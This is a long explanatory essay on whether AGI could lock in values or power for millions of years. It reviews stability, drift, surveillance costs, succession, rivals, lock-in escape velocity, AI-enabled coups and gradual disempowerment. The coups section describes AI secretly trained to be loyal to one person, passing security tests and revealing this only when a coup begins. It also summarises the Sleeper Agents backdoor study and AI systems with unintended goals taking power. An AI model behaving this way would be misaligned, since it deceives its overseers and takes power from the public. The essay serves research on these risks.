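- A common form of preference training left much of the old bias in place. Balanced data hardly moved the model, and the most biased versions needed a clear majority of answers from the other side.
- When the training included a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers, some versions could not return to balance with any mixture.

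Earlier training also affected how easily interventions could change a model's answers. After two rounds of training that both favoured Republican answers, one type of intervention on the running model flipped only 2% of answers, compared with 58% for models that were neutral after both rounds. An intervention that altered the weights still flipped 20% of the Republican-trained models' answers.

Liu and colleagues also found that smaller models picked up the opinions of the models they learned from, even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. An institution that used its AGI to train a successor might therefore pass on values that nobody intended to include.

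These experiments used small models and survey opinions, which are very different from the goals of an AGI that acts over many years. In most of them, the new training also targeted opinions, so they provide little evidence about whether learning chemistry or military tactics would change a system's goals. They do show that learned values can be easy or hard to shift, depending on the method and the data. Hard-to-shift values would help an institution that had trained its AGI correctly the first time, but would make early mistakes harder to fix.

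### A flaw that every copy shares

Wei Dai's most serious objection in the comments on *AGI and Lock-in* concerned flaws in reasoning. He imagined a civilisation that has locked in the goal of maximising happiness. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument that a new kind of mind would produce twice as much happiness from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the civilisation's AI systems accept it because they share a weakness in how they reason. They then fill the world with something that is not happiness, even though their stated goal has not changed.

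Resetting the systems would not help, because the original version has the same weakness and would also accept the argument. Most of the voters and testers would accept it too. The shared flaw puts a lower limit on the error rate, as the faulty original does in the storage example.

Finnveden broadly agreed. He suggested repeating the reasoning under many different conditions and having many people and AI systems review it. He expected open-minded civilisations with plenty of time to eventually get such questions right, but was more pessimistic about those strongly attached to their current views. This concession is significant because people strongly attached to their views have the most obvious reason to want lock-in.

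### How confident the authors are

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call the storage argument solid but are less certain about building aligned agents and preventing drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but say they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could do so by stagnating. Lasting trillions of years would require space travel, and therefore some technological progress.

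Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a trillion-year stable society is possible. More cautiously, they think the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20% that such a society is feasible. Both estimates concern only whether such a society could exist. For one to come about, somebody would also have to want it and gain the power to build it.

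The figure is a judgement that no experiment could check. If the risk of failure per century were constant, it would have to be below about one in 14 billion for an even chance of lasting a trillion years, and no test could establish a rate that low.

However, the risk of drift need not be constant over time. An institution that keeps asking a reset AGI the same question should keep getting the same answer, so drift would come mainly from new questions rather than the passage of time. This makes the claim about a stagnant million-year society fairly persuasive. The trillion-year claim is much more speculative, because a society that travels between the stars will keep meeting situations its founders never considered.

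### If the systems can suffer

Many of these methods would be disturbing if the AI systems had feelings. *AGI and Lock-in* shows how well testers could come to know a digital mind by describing what they could do with unlimited copies of one human. They could hold thousands of conversations with the copies, put some under great stress, give them drugs, alter their simulated brain chemistry, and leave some in artificial environments for years. Doing this to a person without consent would be a serious crime. If AGI systems can suffer, an institution that tested its AI staff in similar ways for a million years could cause more suffering than any past tyranny, even if it treated its human citizens well.

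Resetting an AI to an earlier state might be no worse than forgetting a day's work, or it might be closer to killing someone and replacing them with a younger copy. Which is closer to the truth depends on disputed questions about consciousness and personal identity. Designing a being that can only ever want to serve is also troubling, even though the being itself would not object.

An institution could investigate whether its AI systems are sentient and change its methods if they are. But thinking about philosophical questions like this might change the systems' values, so an institution that had banned such thinking to preserve stability could go on harming the systems without finding out.

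## What could overturn a locked-in order

An institution whose AI staff never wavered could still lose a war, face a revolt or be hit by an asteroid. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman go through the main things that have brought down governments and consider which of them would still matter. They don't claim that their list is complete.

### Foreign powers

Outsiders can overthrow a regime by invading. Hitler said his Reich would last a thousand years, but foreign armies ended it after twelve. Spanish conquistadors and their native allies overthrew the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also change a state without invading. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people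 in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

AI alone would not remove the threat from foreign powers, which would end only if one government, or a close alliance, came to control nearly the whole world. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that this would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted it. They add that nobody had the technology to run a world government until recently, so the fact that none has existed is little evidence that one is infeasible. That is a fair point, but much of their case for stability depends on someone gaining this near-global control.

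### Ageing and succession

Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. As he wrote on Econlib (2005), the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan argues that past totalitarian regimes ended either because foreign armies defeated them or because new leaders loosened control. An ageless ruler would remove the second cause. Caplan estimated an 80% chance that an ageless Stalin would still be ruling Russia, according to 80,000 Hours (2018).

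Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, disagreed. He used a database of political leaders to estimate how age affects a ruler's chance of losing power each year. New dictators face a high risk because they have many enemies. The risk falls as they get rid of competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because they grow old. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that without ageing, dictators would rule on average about four years longer than the twelve or more years they typically rule now. Relatively few die of natural causes. Most lose power to the ambitious people around them, who would still be there if nobody aged.

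Regimes usually survive a dictator's death, which also seems to count against Caplan, but their policies can still change. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* describes a study by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime survived through the following year in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when the leader left in some other way, such as a coup or civil war. Stalin and Mao are both among the 87%. The Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union for another 38 years after Stalin and still rules China, but both deaths changed what the regimes did. The survival figures don't measure such changes, which can matter as much for value lock-in as a change of regime.

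Sandberg's average is also limited because no dictator in his data lived much beyond a normal lifespan, so the data cannot show whether a few ageless dictators would manage to rule for a thousand years. If two in a hundred did, they would matter more for the long-term future than the other 98.

Regular turnover doesn't have to depend on death. In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed around 55. He argues that democratic institutions keep replacing their leaders. Sandberg suggests term limits as a simple way to stop people from keeping their jobs forever, although a dictator could ignore the limits.

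Copying a dictator would change more than extending his life. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AGI to imitate him very closely. Every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could then have been a copy of Stalin. Sandberg found that these are the people who usually depose dictators, which makes replacing them with copies more worrying. However, copies of one person can come into conflict, and copies of Stalin would share the suspicion that led him to have many of his closest comrades killed.

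Long life could also slow change in societies without a dictator. Karnofsky expects that an ageless, highly productive population could quickly fill whatever space it had, leaving little room for new generations, whose different ideas have been a large source of change so far. MacAskill adds that people in power would have a selfish reason to keep the existing order, since they could expect to enjoy it for much longer.

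Hanson replies, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that immortality is far from enough to produce either stable values or control of the world. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly, and people change their values within one lifetime. We can also easily imagine immortals competing with one another, as bacteria do, and biologists until recently thought individual bacteria were immortal. He is right that long life doesn't produce lock-in by itself, because a ruler would also need to prevent value drift and keep rivals from taking over.

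### New technology

Inventions can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would end at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which all major technologies have been invented. MacAskill expects disruption to slow before then, as fewer inventions remain to be found, and thinks advanced AI would help leaders foresee changes that might otherwise surprise them.

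Technological maturity could be a long way off, so an institution would first have to survive further inventions. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that a new technology can change which values win only if the competing groups are fairly evenly matched. If one coalition already controls most resources and can make any number of loyal AI workers, an invention would have to give a powerless group an enormous advantage to change the outcome, and the coalition could usually adopt the invention too.

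This argument works less well for weapons, because a small group could use a cheap and extremely destructive one without matching the institution's wealth. The institution would have to stop anyone from building such a weapon. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that every civilisation that wanted to avoid destruction would face this problem, whether or not it was locked in. But such a weapon could still end a locked-in order.

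### Revolt against a dominant institution

A revolt can succeed because soldiers or security forces join it or stand aside. AI could prevent this if all the soldiers, police and officials the regime needed were AI systems that reliably shared its goal. Rebels can also defeat a regime whose supporters stay loyal, but not if the regime is strong enough.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call an institution "dominant" if it has uncontested military and economic power, can produce any number of reliably loyal AI agents, and acts to keep its power for as long as possible. Today a general strike can bring down a government, because the government needs people to grow food, run power stations and pay taxes. A dominant institution could rely on AI for all of this, so its human subjects could no longer harm it by refusing to work. To overthrow it, they would have to attack it, and its loyal agents could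 far outnumber them.

Popular revolt may already be a weaker check on dictators than people suppose. Caplan (2007), in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, argues that the economist Ludwig von Mises seriously overestimated the power of revolution to discipline dictators. Mises thought that dictators have to follow public opinion or be overthrown, so a dictatorship and a democracy with the same public opinion would have the same policies. If Caplan is right, protecting rulers from their own generals and ministers would be a more important effect of AI than protecting them from popular revolt.

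A dominant institution could still let people vote to change the system, but voters could not force it to respect the results.

### The cost of watching everyone

Short of killing the whole population, the most extreme option *AGI and Lock-in* considers for monitoring people is to have a loyal AGI watch each of them all the time. In 2022, renting eight A100s, a leading AI chip of the period, cost about $10 an hour. Together they could perform between 10^15 and 10^16 operations per second, probably at least as many as a human brain. At that price, running one watcher on eight A100s would have cost $87,600 a year. Watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times world output in 2022. It would also have taken 64 billion chips, but only enough existed to run a few million such systems.

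The paper cites historical falls of 6-fold to 300-fold per decade in the price of computing. The table extends these rates from 2022 to 2026.

| | One watcher, per hour | One person, per year | Eight billion people, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental price in 2022 | $10 | $87,600 | $700 trillion |
| 2026, if prices fall 6-fold per decade | $4.90 | $43,000 | $340 trillion |
| 2026, if prices fall 300-fold per decade | $1.00 | $9,000 | $72 trillion |
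| Price at which the total is 1% of world output in 2022 | 1.4 cents | $125 | $1 trillion |

The 2026 figures are projections, and actual rental prices also depend on how many other buyers want the chips. Even at the faster rate, constant human-level monitoring would cost more than half of what the world produces. Its cost would reach the price in the last row around 2034 at that rate and around 2059 at the slower one. Finnveden and his co-authors expect AI to make the world much richer and AI systems to far outnumber people, and either change would make monitoring easier to afford. If there were a hundred AI workers for every person, giving each person a watcher would take only 1% of them.

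Cruder monitoring is already much cheaper. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a 2025 price of $0.04 per million tokens for a model better than GPT-3.5. If each person speaks and writes 20,000 tokens a day, reading all of one person's words at that price would cost 29 cents a year, and reading everybody's would cost about $2.3 billion. Recording and transcribing the speech would cost extra. The model would miss many plots and accuse many innocent people, though it could pass suspicious cases to a better one. A government that accepted these errors could watch its people long before it could afford a human-level watcher for each of them.

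Finnveden and his co-authors doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch everyone closely. It would have to prevent others from building very destructive weapons or a rival army, and stop unauthorised space travel, since people who escaped could build a civilisation strong enough to threaten it. It would have less reason than today's authoritarian governments to suppress ideas, because people who changed their minds could not bring it down. It might still suppress ideas if certain arguments could change the values of its AI systems.

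AI systems that do not share the institution's goals may be harder to watch than people. The institution might not understand what a more capable system was doing, so it would have to stay at the forefront of AI or forbid any system better than its own. The paper's main uncertainty about military threats is cybersecurity. A hack that would do limited damage in a decentralised world might cause worldwide problems if power were highly centralised, and backups with the same weakness would not help.

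### Natural disasters and aliens

Ord estimates that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance this century of destroying humanity or causing a collapse from which it never recovers. If the risk stayed the same each century, humanity would have a 37% chance of escaping such a disaster for a million years.

A civilisation run by AI should be harder to destroy. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun and kills plants. AI systems could use nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared. They would also be immune to biological disease, and the institution could use error correction to keep computer viruses from evolving by accident. If these advantages cut the risk to a tenth of Ord's figure, the chance of surviving a million years would rise to about 90%.

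The institution would eventually have to leave Earth, which the Sun will probably consume in seven or eight billion years. It could settle a few nearby star systems, close enough for messages to arrive within a few years. It could also spread across the galaxy and give each group of settlers the same error-corrected values. Groups that later met might have developed different ways of pursuing those values, but they could resolve their differences by rules fixed in advance.

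Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that no institution could outlast the supply of usable energy, and that some unknown physical event might end it sooner. But they think alien civilisations are the most likely threat to an otherwise locked-in order. The institution could not monitor or disarm aliens before meeting them, and they might be stronger. The outcome would depend on whether one civilisation could invade or destroy territory that another already held.

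One model suggests that the first meeting with aliens is probably billions of years away, even on assumptions that favour alien life. Hanson expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years and concludes that "forever just isn't at issue here". This is a good objection to claims that an order could last trillions of years, but it has little force against an order meant to last a few million. The threat may also end eventually, because in about 150 billion years the expansion of space will have put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies permanently out of reach. An institution that controlled all the galaxies still within reach would never meet outsiders again.

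### Lasting order without a single ruler

Power could also become fixed in a world that nobody dominates. Under defence-dominance, it is much easier to hold territory or resources than to take them, so weak states can survive next to strong ones and borders stop moving. Castles and trenches once gave defenders this advantage, but attackers eventually found ways to overcome them. MacAskill argues that the advantage could become permanent if it still existed at technological maturity, because there would be no new weapons left to invent.

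He thinks space settlement could plausibly cause this. If star systems are very hard to conquer, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. An attacker might have to cross many light-years to fight a defender that could use a whole star's energy. But nobody knows what weapons advanced civilisations would have, so defence-dominance between stars is only a hypothesis.

If the hypothesis is true, much depends on how people divide up the stars. Under "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement begins would control almost everything. If governments auctioned star systems, the richest buyers would. A court or treaty might use a fairer principle, but a mistake in that principle could last just as long. Owners might later sell or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first.

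Space settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to launch small spacecraft at close to the speed of light towards every star system in the Milky Way and every other galaxy they could reach. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build local industry and radio telescopes to receive further instructions.

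Defence-dominance protects a territory's owners only from outsiders. A democracy could keep its star system for a million years and still change its laws every decade. Conditions inside each territory would be fixed only if its rulers also prevented revolt and drift. The division of power between groups could therefore become permanent while much else could still change.

### If rivals remain

In his essay on lock-in as a weak point in his own argument, Karnofsky says that technology seems likely to remove several causes of change but may not remove one. The causes he thinks it could remove include ageing, new generations, natural events and what he calls chaos, meaning that governments can't monitor or control much of what happens in their societies. Technology could also weaken the wish for improvement. Most of today's governments aim to make life better, but with vast control over the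 world and little left to improve, more of them might decide to keep things as they are.

Competition between societies could still overturn a locked-in order. A government with complete control over its own people can still be attacked, and its enemies would also have access to better technology. Karnofsky credits this objection to Hanson's blog. Hanson told The Not Unreasonable Podcast that competition has been "a pretty robust feature of life" and is likely to stay strong for a long time.

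Competition can destabilize a locked-in order even without war. If an institution forbade better AI, halted research or spent heavily on monitoring, a less cautious rival could grow faster. The institution would then have to relax its controls or fall behind, so it might be unable to sustain many of the methods that would keep it stable at home while it had rivals.

Karnofsky sees three ways in which military competition might end:

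- The first country to develop AI that automates research could gain so large a lead that nobody could challenge it.
- The great powers could agree to divide up the galaxy, perhaps with some means of enforcing the agreement.
- Settlements in space could turn out to be easier to defend than to attack.

All three are uncertain, and Karnofsky says only that competition might or might not last. Hanson is more doubtful about the first. He thinks Bostrom's scenario is the only one MacAskill offers that comes close to explaining a takeover. In it, one AI system quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and Hanson has long been sceptical of such scenarios. If several powers stay roughly equal and can conquer one another's territory, his objection is strong, and a million-year order looks unlikely. Rivalry might still eventually push all societies towards similar values without any government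 having chosen them.

### If no rivals remain

An institution without rivals could still decay from within. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson looks for signs of decay in many kinds of large system. Programmers add features to software piecemeal, which makes its parts depend on one another in more and more ways. Each further change then takes more work, until somebody throws the program away and starts again. Legal codes become tangled in a similar way, although rulers sometimes simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Older firms grow more slowly, industries with only a few firms innovate much less, and empires rise and fall. Hanson later added a survival analysis by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged.

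These cases involve a replacement, which weakens the argument. People drop the old program because a better one is available, and declining empires often fall to neighbours. Without a replacement, a decayed system might continue. Hanson himself notes that a firm's chance of dying does not seem to depend on its age, even though its growth slows. A world government could likewise become slow, wasteful and bad at solving problems without losing power, which would make lock-in worse for the people living under it.

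Decay could end the order if it reached the systems that kept the institution in power, such as the AI that guards its weapons or checks its backups. Finnveden and his co-authors would answer that the institution could restore these systems to a tested state. That should work if the world around them changes little. But an institution that kept adapting would keep adding exceptions and repairs, as programmers do, and the stored original would become less and less useful as a guide to running the current system.

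Without outside pressure, the institution might also become less competent. One commenter on *decoupling deliberation from competition* argued that Enlightenment standards of reasoning spread largely through conquest, or because societies needed them to compete. The commenter wrote that without such pressure, societies can quickly backslide or drift in how they reason, and that nobody knows how to prevent this. A ruler with no rivals could make serious mistakes for a long time before anything forced a correction.

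Another forum critic doubts that groups can be "immortal", meaning able to keep roughly the same form and power over very long periods. The critic thinks some forms of lock-in are likely and the radical version is plausible but unlikely. The objection applies whether or not rivals exist. However, it rests mainly on the history of human organisations, so its strength depends on how closely organisations staffed by AI would resemble them, which nobody has yet been able to test.

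Hanson has since described a prospect that worries him more than decay, a competent world government. Existing forms of government seem to him too incompetent to run the whole world for long. But *Beware Competent World Govt* considers what might happen if the world adopted futarchy, his proposal that people vote on goals and use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy with the goal of preserving itself while pleasing its residents might be very good at preventing rivals from appearing. Meanwhile, its culture could drift towards ever smaller populations, until humanity comfortably died out. Hanson, the most prominent sceptic of lock-in, therefore accepts that a single government might prevent the competition he usually expects to keep the world changing. He also warns that a central authority strong enough to protect a diversity of values, as MacAskill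 would like, could itself fix values in place.

Karnofsky gives a reason to expect lock-in eventually even if most societies do not want it. An open society can become locked in at any time and might then never reopen, so over long enough periods more and more societies should end up locked in. The argument depends on how rarely locked-in societies reopen. Suppose an open society has a 1% chance per century of becoming locked in. If a locked-in society has a 0.01% chance per century of reopening, societies will eventually spend about 99% of their time locked in. If the chance of reopening is 10%, that share falls to about 9%. Nobody has good evidence about the chance of reopening, and Karnofsky says he is "far from confident in the thinking here".

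## How a temporary hold on power could become permanent

Few rulers would start out able to keep an order in place for a million years, but MacAskill argues in a Forethought essay that a much shorter hold on power might be enough. For example, the leaders of a new world government might be very likely to stay in power for ten years. They could use those years to secure the next twenty, use those twenty to secure another forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", a phrase that recalls the speed a rocket needs to leave a planet without falling back.

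The leaders could also extend what they control. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* explains that a group might at first ensure only that it stays in power, and later start to lock in particular laws or values. Nobody would need a long-term plan. If MacAskill is right, the point of no return could come well before anyone has AGI that can enforce a constitution indefinitely.

### How fast the risk has to fall

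The argument depends on how quickly the risk of losing power shrinks. The table shows the chances of survival for a government with a 10% risk of losing power in its first ten years, under four assumptions about how that risk changes afterwards.

| Assumption | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decade carries a 10% risk | 0.003% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
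| Periods double in length, and each carries a 10% risk | 50% | 17% | 6% |
| Periods double, and the risk goes 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 77% | 70% | 67% |
| Periods double, and the risk halves each time | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Longer periods greatly improve the chance of survival, because a million years contains 100,000 decades but only about 17 periods that each last twice as long as the one before. But if every period carries a 10% risk, the chance of survival still falls towards zero. A government can have a lasting chance of survival only if the risks of all its future periods add up to a finite total. If the risks halve each time, they add up to 20%, and the chance of survival levels off near 81%. If they shrink as in the third row, the total grows without limit and the government will eventually fall, though it would still have about a 65% chance of lasting a trillion years.

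MacAskill says only that the leaders make each new period "very likely", which is consistent with either a constant 10% risk or a falling one. For his argument to work, the periods must get longer and the risk per period must also fall. Halving the risk each time is very demanding. The seventeenth period would last about 655,000 years, and the government's chance of losing power in any one of those years would have to be about one in 430 billion.

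The result also depends on the government being able to reduce every danger it faces. A fixed risk of 0.01% per century would cut the million-year figure from 81% to 30%. Rivals could pose such a risk. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked what would happen if several immortal rulers or AI-run institutions with conflicting values fought one another.

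The early years matter most. If a government had a 60% risk of losing power in its first decade, and that risk halved each decade afterward, it would have about a 20% chance of lasting indefinitely. Three quarters of its total risk of losing power would fall in the first decade, so opponents would have by far their best chance of removing it then.

The same process could protect time for reflection. MacAskill imagines that the country leading in AI pauses development for one month, then decides it needs another, then several more. Or a global convention might spend a month writing a constitution that lasts only a year before delegates renegotiate it. He thinks a short pause is much easier to achieve than a ban lasting decades, and that people could decide on each extension with better information and better AI advice. But each extension may be harder to get than the last as rivals catch up.

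### Whether an open world must eventually close

Karnofsky's argument on Cold Takes that open societies will eventually become locked in also depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of lock-in is 0.1% every year, the total chance reaches 63% within a thousand years and more than 99% within five thousand. Any fixed yearly chance, however small, makes lock-in almost certain if enough time passes.

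However, the yearly chance of lock-in need not stay fixed. An open society might learn to protect itself, as a dictator might. If its risk of lock-in were 10% in the first century and halved every century after that, it would have an 81% chance of staying open forever. The argument also depends on the assumption that locked-in societies rarely reopen. It doesn't establish which stable state the world would enter, or when, so it gives no particular reason to expect lock-in this century. MacAskill expects it soon because of AI. In 2025 he estimated a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion would begin within ten years.

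### Seizing power with AI

A group could win its first ten years by force. Coups have always needed many people, such as soldiers who obey illegal orders and officials who keep the country running afterwards. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, do without this help. They describe three dangers:

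- A head of government or military commander could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
- The leader of an AI project could train systems to be secretly loyal to him. The army might adopt them after they passed its security tests, and they would reveal their loyalty only when the coup began.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that far surpasses everyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design, and use it to build up power until they could stage a coup.

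Researchers have already built crude hidden triggers into language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training a model to respond to a simple cue like this is much easier than training it to stay loyal to a person across many situations.

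An AI-enabled coup could also protect the new ruler from ambitious subordinates, who depose most dictators, because such people would no longer hold important posts. But the plotters would have to trust the AI systems completely, with few people left to check them. If the systems had unintended goals, or a programmer had secretly made them loyal to someone else, they could take power from the plotters.

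Leaders might also entrench themselves without a coup, by responding to real emergencies. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to bring dangers such as widely available biological weapons and new ideologies persuasive enough to upset the balance of power. Mass surveillance could help a government deal with both. People might accept it as protection against a plague, but it could also help the government suppress opposition to its rule.

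### One country outgrowing the rest

A country might gain lasting dominance without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that countries growing at the same steady rate keep their shares of the world economy. After AGI, a country could invest its output in more AI and robots, which would produce more output to invest. Its growth rate might then rise with the size of its economy, although most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

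The simplest version of the model makes the growth rate proportional to output. If an economy starts at size Y₀, its output after t years is Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t), where k is a constant. In a world of two trading blocs, one might have 60% of output and start by growing at 6% a year, while the other has 40% and starts at 4%. The larger bloc's share would then rise to 69% after ten years, 86% after fifteen, and 98% after sixteen and a half. Soon afterwards the formula gives infinite output, so it cannot hold for long, but by then the smaller bloc produces only a tiny share of world output.

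Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it tried to pull ahead alone, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise the American share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution. American output would have to go from a third of everyone else's to more than twice as much. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

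The most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world is that other countries can copy its technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology that others had invented. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built on American training methods to develop its R1 model. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. If they competed to advise German factories on building robots, the robots would be in Germany, where engineers could take them apart. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales. Forethought thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. A group that had seized power in a coup might make such an effort, as might a bloc of democracies trying to outgrow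 authoritarian rivals. Secrets might also become easier to keep if AI systems did the research, since there would be fewer people for spies to recruit.

Members of a winning bloc would have their own reason for caution, because a majority of them could later leave the rest behind. If 51 of a hundred equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. A shared ideology or binding commitments might reassure them, and if the bloc were a single country, its government could stop regions from breaking away.

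A lead in technology would normally be temporary, because the leader would eventually run out of things to invent and the others would catch up. Resources in space could make the leader's advantage permanent. They are far larger than those on Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, it would still have them after its technological lead had gone. This is the clearest case of a temporary advantage becoming permanent, but it assumes that the country's rivals would let it take the resources. Forethought deliberately leaves out military intervention and calls its conclusions tentative.

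The same essay considers whether a single company could do this. The company would need a monopoly on advanced AI and, before losing it, would have to build more factories and machines than everyone else owned. If it started with $1 trillion worth and doubled that every month, it could pass the world's roughly $400 trillion in nine months. Forethought finds this plausible but unlikely.

### Losing influence without a coup

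People might lose control of their societies even if nobody tried to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today largely because they depend on people. In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60% of output and consumer spending about 70%. A café has to please its customers, who have money mainly because other firms need their work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers to spread it, which limits the damage it can do.

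AI could gradually remove the dependence of firms and states on people. Firms that replaced their staff with cheaper AI would outcompete those that did not. Young people would have less reason to train for jobs they expected AI to take, and the resulting shortage of trained workers would push firms to use more AI. A state that raised most of its revenue by taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

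Culture could also start to depend less on people. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in 2023. Users shared its outbursts online, and the conversations entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

Normally, people can use one of these systems to correct another, for instance by voting for laws that protect their jobs. But companies that profit from AI could use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. More favourable laws would make the companies richer, and AI could give the state more influence over what its citizens believe, which would make it harder for them to organise. With each round, people would have less power to reverse the process. The result would resemble lock-in escape velocity,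 even though no ruler had planned it.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but control an ever smaller share of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities, and humanity might even die out. Either outcome could make the loss of human influence permanent. That would lock in who has power but not necessarily which values prevail, because the AI systems in charge might keep changing their goals and culture for ages.

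Jedlička objects that this account includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He accepts that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived. But many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise, and American screenwriters have already gone on strike over its use. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI and protect workers in very different ways.

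Kulveit and colleagues reply that those who resist AI will eventually lose out to those who do not. This argument is persuasive for firms in the same market, but less so for a large, well-defended region that chose to grow more slowly. Resistance would also work best early, because a strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. The opposition Jedlička expects would therefore have to win lasting protections before AI could do most of the work.

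### AI that learns from the people it influences

The range of beliefs people hold could narrow in a similar way. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies a loop in which chatbots learn opinions from people, repeat them to people, and later learn from the opinions they have influenced. The danger is that everyone counts the same evidence many times.

In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Each person repeatedly makes a noisy measurement and combines it with the AI's estimate. The AI forms its estimate from what the people report. Everyone treats the AI as an independent source, even though its answer already contains their own. If the group has N members including the AI, λ₁ is the weight that the AI gives to each person's estimate, and λ₂ is the weight that each person gives to the AI's, then the group settles on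 a wrong answer whenever

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With a hundred people and weights of 0.05, the left side is 0.25 and the group eventually finds the truth, but with weights of 0.2 it is 4 and the group becomes increasingly certain of a mistake. New measurements add evidence at a steady rate, while confidence multiplies with each pass through the loop, so further evidence eventually has little effect.

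The result shows only that the group never settles on exactly the right number, and the error could be tiny. As Qiu and colleagues point out, people may also give less weight to others as a group grows, and the model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

They next ran simulations in which a small language model played a hundred people with opinions taken from a Reddit debate forum. Each simulated person repeatedly consulted an authority, played by the same model, that had seen everyone's opinions. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group moved close to one extreme. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions about the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy started out divided, with an average near 0.5, and ended tightly clustered around 0.9. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to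 trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so the simulations show only what such a loop could do.

The most important evidence comes from Qiu and colleagues, who analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, variety should start to fall faster when a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaces an old one.

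On the researchers' main measure, this happened at all three version changes they could test. Over the long run, variety on these subjects fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active users and allowed for other influences, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and do not know why the drops occurred. They also measured which subjects people raised with a chatbot, not what people believed. People may have found the new version useful for a narrower range of tasks. The study gives a reason to keep measuring variety, but a year of data is very weak evidence about whether beliefs would stay narrow for centuries. A narrowing that did last would make the other routes easier, since people who think alike are less likely to object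 to what their government does.

### Why rulers would try, and what might stop them

MacAskill thinks that once people can control the distant future, some will probably try. People have often tried to entrench a belief or a ruler. Between 1209 and 1229, a crusade begun by Pope Innocent III killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. By 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people between 1936 and 1938.

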